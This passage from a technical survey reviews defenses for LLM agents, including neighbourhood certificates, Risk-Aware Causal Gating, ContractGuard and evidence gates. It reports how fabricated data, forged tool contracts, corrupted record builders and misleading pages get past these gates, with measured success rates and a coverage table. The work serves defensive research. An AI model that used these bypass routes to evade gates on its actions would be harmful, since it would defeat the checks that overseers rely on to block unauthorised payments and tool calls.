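Even then, some combinations would get through, because CaMeL assumes that its source labels are correct. If a faulty cache labeled the attacker's score as trusted, CaMeL would allow it. The certificate would then help only if the true record were within its budget.

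## Attacks that fall outside the guarantees

A neighbourhood certificate covers errors up to a stated size, but an attacker who controls a data source can make the error as large as they like. The other guarantees also depend on assumptions that an attacker can target, such as that tool descriptions are honest or that an account of what is on a screen is correct. Researchers have measured what happens when several of these assumptions fail.

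### Fabricated data

Delattre and colleagues ran a control test in which the tool itself returned a false record. The policy forbade the action under the true record, and the researchers varied how much the false record differed from it.

| Gap between the false and the true record | Share of false records the gate allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 28.3% |
| 0.80 | 100% |

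Up to a gap of 0.10, the certificate guarantees that there are no violations, because the true record lies in the neighbourhood of the false one. The certificate does not cover a gap of 0.20, and the lack of violations there probably reflects which records were in the test. In the payments example, a sanctions screen with a true score of 0.55 has to appear as 0.42 to get approved, a gap of 0.13, while a true score of 0.90 needs a gap of 0.48. A gap of 0.20 is therefore enough to get records just over the limit approved, but the test seems to have contained no such records. In other tests, exceeding the certified range by just 0.01 caused some violations.

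Raising the budget ε is a poor remedy because even at ε = 0.40, an attacker could still fabricate an error larger than that, and the gate would approve only payments with a score of 0.12 or less.

Signatures help against tampering with a record on its way to the gate, but not against an attacker who controls the signing service, because a signature shows only who sent the record, not whether it is true. The best available defense is to get the value that determines the gate's decision from a second, independent source as well, and refuse the action if the two disagree. This makes fabrication harder, but it fails if the attacker controls both sources or if both copy from the same database.

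### A corrupted record builder

Code between the tool and the gate turns raw output into typed labels and numbers. This code is part of the trusted computing base, so the certificate assumes that it works. Delattre and colleagues tested this assumption by making the code flip a field at random. The false-allow rate rose from 0 to 0.25% when the field was flipped 5% of the time, and to 1.67% at 40%.

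These rates are low because the flips were random, and many random flips leave the decision unchanged or make it stricter. An attacker would choose only the flips that help the attack. Someone with full control of the code could also write any record, which amounts to fabricating the data.

The gate in this test also evaluated a single record and trusted the source label it received, so the 1.67% does not measure the failure rate of a neighbourhood certificate. Such a certificate tolerates one wrong label but does not protect against a builder that changes several fields.

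A company can reduce this risk by keeping the code small enough to review in full. It can also have a second, separately written program build the record from the same raw output, and block the action if the two records differ. This comparison would catch a fault in one program but not false raw output.

### Tool contracts that the gate takes on trust

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which acts before the model proposes anything. It hides dangerous tools from the model until the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the tool for sending emails stays hidden. If the email contains an instruction to forward it to an outsider, the model cannot do so, even if it tries to obey.

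The gate decides what to show by reading each tool's contract, which states:

- which facts must hold before the tool can run (its preconditions);
- which facts hold afterwards (its effects);
- what it costs to use;
- whether its risk is low, medium or high;
- which authorisations a medium-risk or high-risk tool requires, such as a confirmed recipient.

From the contracts, the gate works out the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal. The score of a sequence is

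Σ cost + λ · Σ risk,

where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and λ sets how strongly the gate avoids risk. With the default λ of 2 and a cost of 1 per tool, one high-risk step scores 9. The gate therefore prefers a harmless route of up to eight steps. If the best route does include a risky tool, the gate hides that tool until its authorisations are in place.

The method depends on two further conditions. First, only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, may record an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text record one, the defence collapsed. Second, the surrounding software must reject calls to hidden tools, in case the model guesses a tool's name. When both conditions held, no injection in their benchmark led to a call to a targeted high-risk tool that the gate had hidden, and tests with seven commercial and open models showed the same pattern. The method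 does not prevent misuse of an authorised tool or wrong arguments in a call to it.

The gate also has no independent way to find out what a tool does. Contracts may come from outside suppliers, and a false one can make the gate reveal a dangerous tool without anyone having to deceive the model. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, measured this on their own gate with eight high-risk tools:

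| Falsified part of the contract | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Preconditions only | 0% |
| Effects only | 0% |
| Risk level only | 25% |
| Required authorisations only | 25% |
| Preconditions and effects together | 100% |

False preconditions and effects together can make a dangerous tool look like the shortest route to the goal. Iyer and Babu conclude that these two fields matter more than the risk level, because the gate first checks whether the task needs the tool. This holds for tools the task does not need, but when the tool is needed, a false risk level can remove the only remaining check, which probably explains the 25%.

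Raising the risk multiplier λ, even to 100, did not help against the main attack. The forged contract also listed the tool as low-risk, so λ multiplied a risk of zero.

Their remedy, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

1. It accepts a contract only with a trusted signature. Otherwise it uses a trusted reference copy, or drops the tool if there is none.
2. It compares the preconditions, effects, risk level and authorisations with the reference copy, and restores any that differ.
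3. When a tool runs, it compares the output with the declared effects and discards any undeclared fact, so that a tool cannot secretly authorise a later call.

To test these checks, Iyer and Babu defined 256 combinations of alterations for each of the eight tools and searched them for one that worked. With no checks, only the first, or the first two, they found one for every tool except one that its task could legitimately use. With all three checks, no combination worked. The search covered every combination in the model, so the result is stronger than testing a sample would give, but it does not extend to alterations outside the model.

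The search had also exposed a flaw in an earlier version of the second check, which let an attacker delete a tool's required authorisations while keeping a trusted signature.

In a further test, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were given a forged contract. They called the dangerous tool in all 24 trials without ContractGuard and in none with it. With honest contracts, ContractGuard removed no tools and did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The same two researchers designed ContractGuard, the benchmark and the attacks, so an outside test would be valuable.

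ContractGuard depends on the reference copies being intact. If an attacker changes them, it will "restore" the attacker's values. The third check also comes too late for irreversible actions, since discarding a false fact does not reverse a payment the tool has already made. Iyer and Babu recommend pairing it with a check before the action, such as a trial run or human confirmation.

A written policy needs the same protection. If someone changes the sanctions limit from 0.52 to 0.90, an exact certificate will correctly prove that a payment is safe under the wrong limit. Signing the policy and comparing it with a reviewed copy would catch the change.

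### False facts from the model

An agent that works from screenshots and documents can misread them, for example by reporting that a payment page belongs to an approved supplier when it does not. If the software allows a payment based on that report, the agent's mistake is enough to get the payment authorised. An attacker can encourage such mistakes with a misleading page that contains no instruction for an injection filter to detect.

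Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, propose evidence-carrying agents, in which the model may suggest an action but cannot supply the facts that authorise it. A call goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A schema lists the facts that the action requires. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must match what the user wanted, and the attachment must be allowed.
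3. Separate verifiers examine the original page or document. One reads the page's code, one recognises text in the image, and one reads the accessibility data that screen readers use.
4. Each verifier issues a typed record of what it found and where.
5. A fixed rule allows the action only if an acceptable record supports every required fact. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks the user.

Zhang and colleagues call these records certificates, but they are findings that can be wrong and not proofs. The guarantee therefore depends on three kinds of error. Let δ₁ be the probability that the schema omits a fact that matters, δ₂ the probability that a software fault bypasses the rule, and εₚ the probability that a verifier wrongly confirms an unsupported fact *p*. The probability that an unsupported claim gets an action approved is then at most

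δ₁ + δ₂ + Σ εₚ,

where the sum covers all the unsupported facts that the action requires. If δ₁ is 2%, δ₂ is 0.1% and two unsupported facts each have an εₚ of 1%, the bound is 4.1%.

The largest test replayed 7,488 tasks planned by GPT-5.4, of which 4,805 were unsafe. Without a gate, the agent carried out every unsafe action. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced the share carried out to 58.19%, and the evidence gate reduced it to zero while allowing all the harmless tasks. However, the replay assumed that every record was correct, so it tested only whether the rule worked as designed. Zhang and colleagues call it a sanity check.

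The safety instruction let through 50.96% of the attacks that used injected commands and 85.70% of those that relied on false facts. It warns the agent to ignore hostile commands, so it is of little use against attacks that contain none.

Two smaller tests used real verifiers. In 200 generated tasks, none of the 140 unsafe actions passed, which is compatible with a true pass rate of up to 2.67%. No unsafe actions passed in 120 browser tasks either, and the agent completed 85.7% of the harmless ones.

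Much of this protection came from comparing several verifiers. When the gate used only one, 40% of the attacks based on false facts got through. If two verifiers err independently, each 2% of the time, both err in 0.04% of cases. But an attacker who controls the whole page can try to fool both at once, and the verifiers' errors are then no longer independent. All 100 attempts succeeded in one such test against verifiers without the latest fixes, but none of 300 succeeded after the fixes.

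In a broader set of attacks on the verifiers, 15% of 1,500 attempts got past the gate before the fixes and none of 1,700 did afterwards. Zhang and colleagues designed the fixes for these kinds of attack, so the second result is weak evidence of how the gate would handle new kinds. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attempts that altered a page's structure or metadata fooled the software that reads the page, which suggests that new kinds exist.

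Incomplete schemas may be a larger problem. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it included only 23 of the 50 facts that experts considered necessary. After a round of repairs and an expert review that took less than a minute per tool, the schemas contained all 50.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a language-model judge cannot replace the gate, because GPT-5.4 allowed 99.25% of unsafe actions in that role. But it allowed only about 85% of harmless actions, which suggests it may have lacked the information that made an action unsafe. The result is therefore weak evidence against judges in general.

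### A permitted action that nobody wanted

A neighbourhood certificate covers many possible records but only the action the agent proposed, so it cannot stop a permitted payment that nobody requested.

Delattre and colleagues tested two versions of this problem, both caused by misleading tool descriptions. In the first, the agent chose the wrong tool within one group of actions. This amounted to one wrong label, which the budget covers, and the certificate reduced unsafe executions from 100% to zero. In the second, the agent chose a different kind of action, and the residual was 0.31. The researchers leave the choice of tool to other defences.

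A more accurate risk record would not help, because the missing information is the user's request. The best defense is a separate check that the action serves that request, such as the task-bound capabilities that Aljumaily and colleagues tested. Risk-Aware Causal Gating also helps by hiding tools that the task does not need.

### Which guarantee covers which attack

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers and names five ways untrusted content can do harm. It can redirect what the agent does, misuse its tools, corrupt its stored state, leak sensitive information or trigger harmful actions outside the system. The table below has no separate row for leaks because several of the attacks in it can cause one. Separating data from control addresses leaks most directly. A neighbourhood certificate prevents a leak only if the policy restricts the recipient.

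"Covered" refers only to the harm a guarantee addresses. For a neighbourhood certificate, that harm is a wrong verdict, not a bad proposal. The first column of guarantees assumes an exact test of a written policy. The whole-task filter is Baheri and Wei's, and the last column combines Risk-Aware Causal Gating, ContractGuard and the evidence gate. The entries for the calibrated judge are weaker than they look, because an attacker who adapts to the judge will usually break exchangeability. All the guarantees require complete mediation, because a gate cannot stop an effect the agent can reach by another route.

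| Attack | Neighbourhood certificate | Calibrated judge | Separation of data from control | Certificates for tool choice and memory | Whole-task filter | Contract and evidence checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded data error | Covered | Covered if violations are exchangeable | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the tracked facts are correct and sufficient | Covered if a verifier detects it |
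| Fabricated data | Not covered | Covered if violations are exchangeable | Covered if the source is labelled untrusted | Not covered | Covered if the tracked facts are correct and sufficient | Covered if a verifier detects it |
| Injected text | Covered if it cannot alter the record | Covered if violations are exchangeable | Covered if the labels and policy are correct | Not covered | Covered if the tracked facts are correct and sufficient | Covered if text cannot authorise a call |
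| Poisoned tool description | Covered if it causes at most one wrong label | Covered if violations are exchangeable | Not covered | Covered on average if the attacker resembles the tested one | Covered if the tracked facts are correct and sufficient | Covered if the reference contracts are genuine |
| Poisoned memory | Covered if it cannot alter the record | Covered if violations are exchangeable | Covered if stored notes keep their labels | Covered if the number of poisoned entries stays within the budget | Covered if the tracked facts are correct and sufficient | Covered if memory cannot authorise a call |
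| Corrupted policy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the reference contracts are genuine |
| Combined actions | Not covered | Covered if whole tasks are exchangeable | Covered for data leaks if the labels are correct | Not covered | Covered if the tracked facts are correct and sufficient | Not covered |
| Ungated route | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
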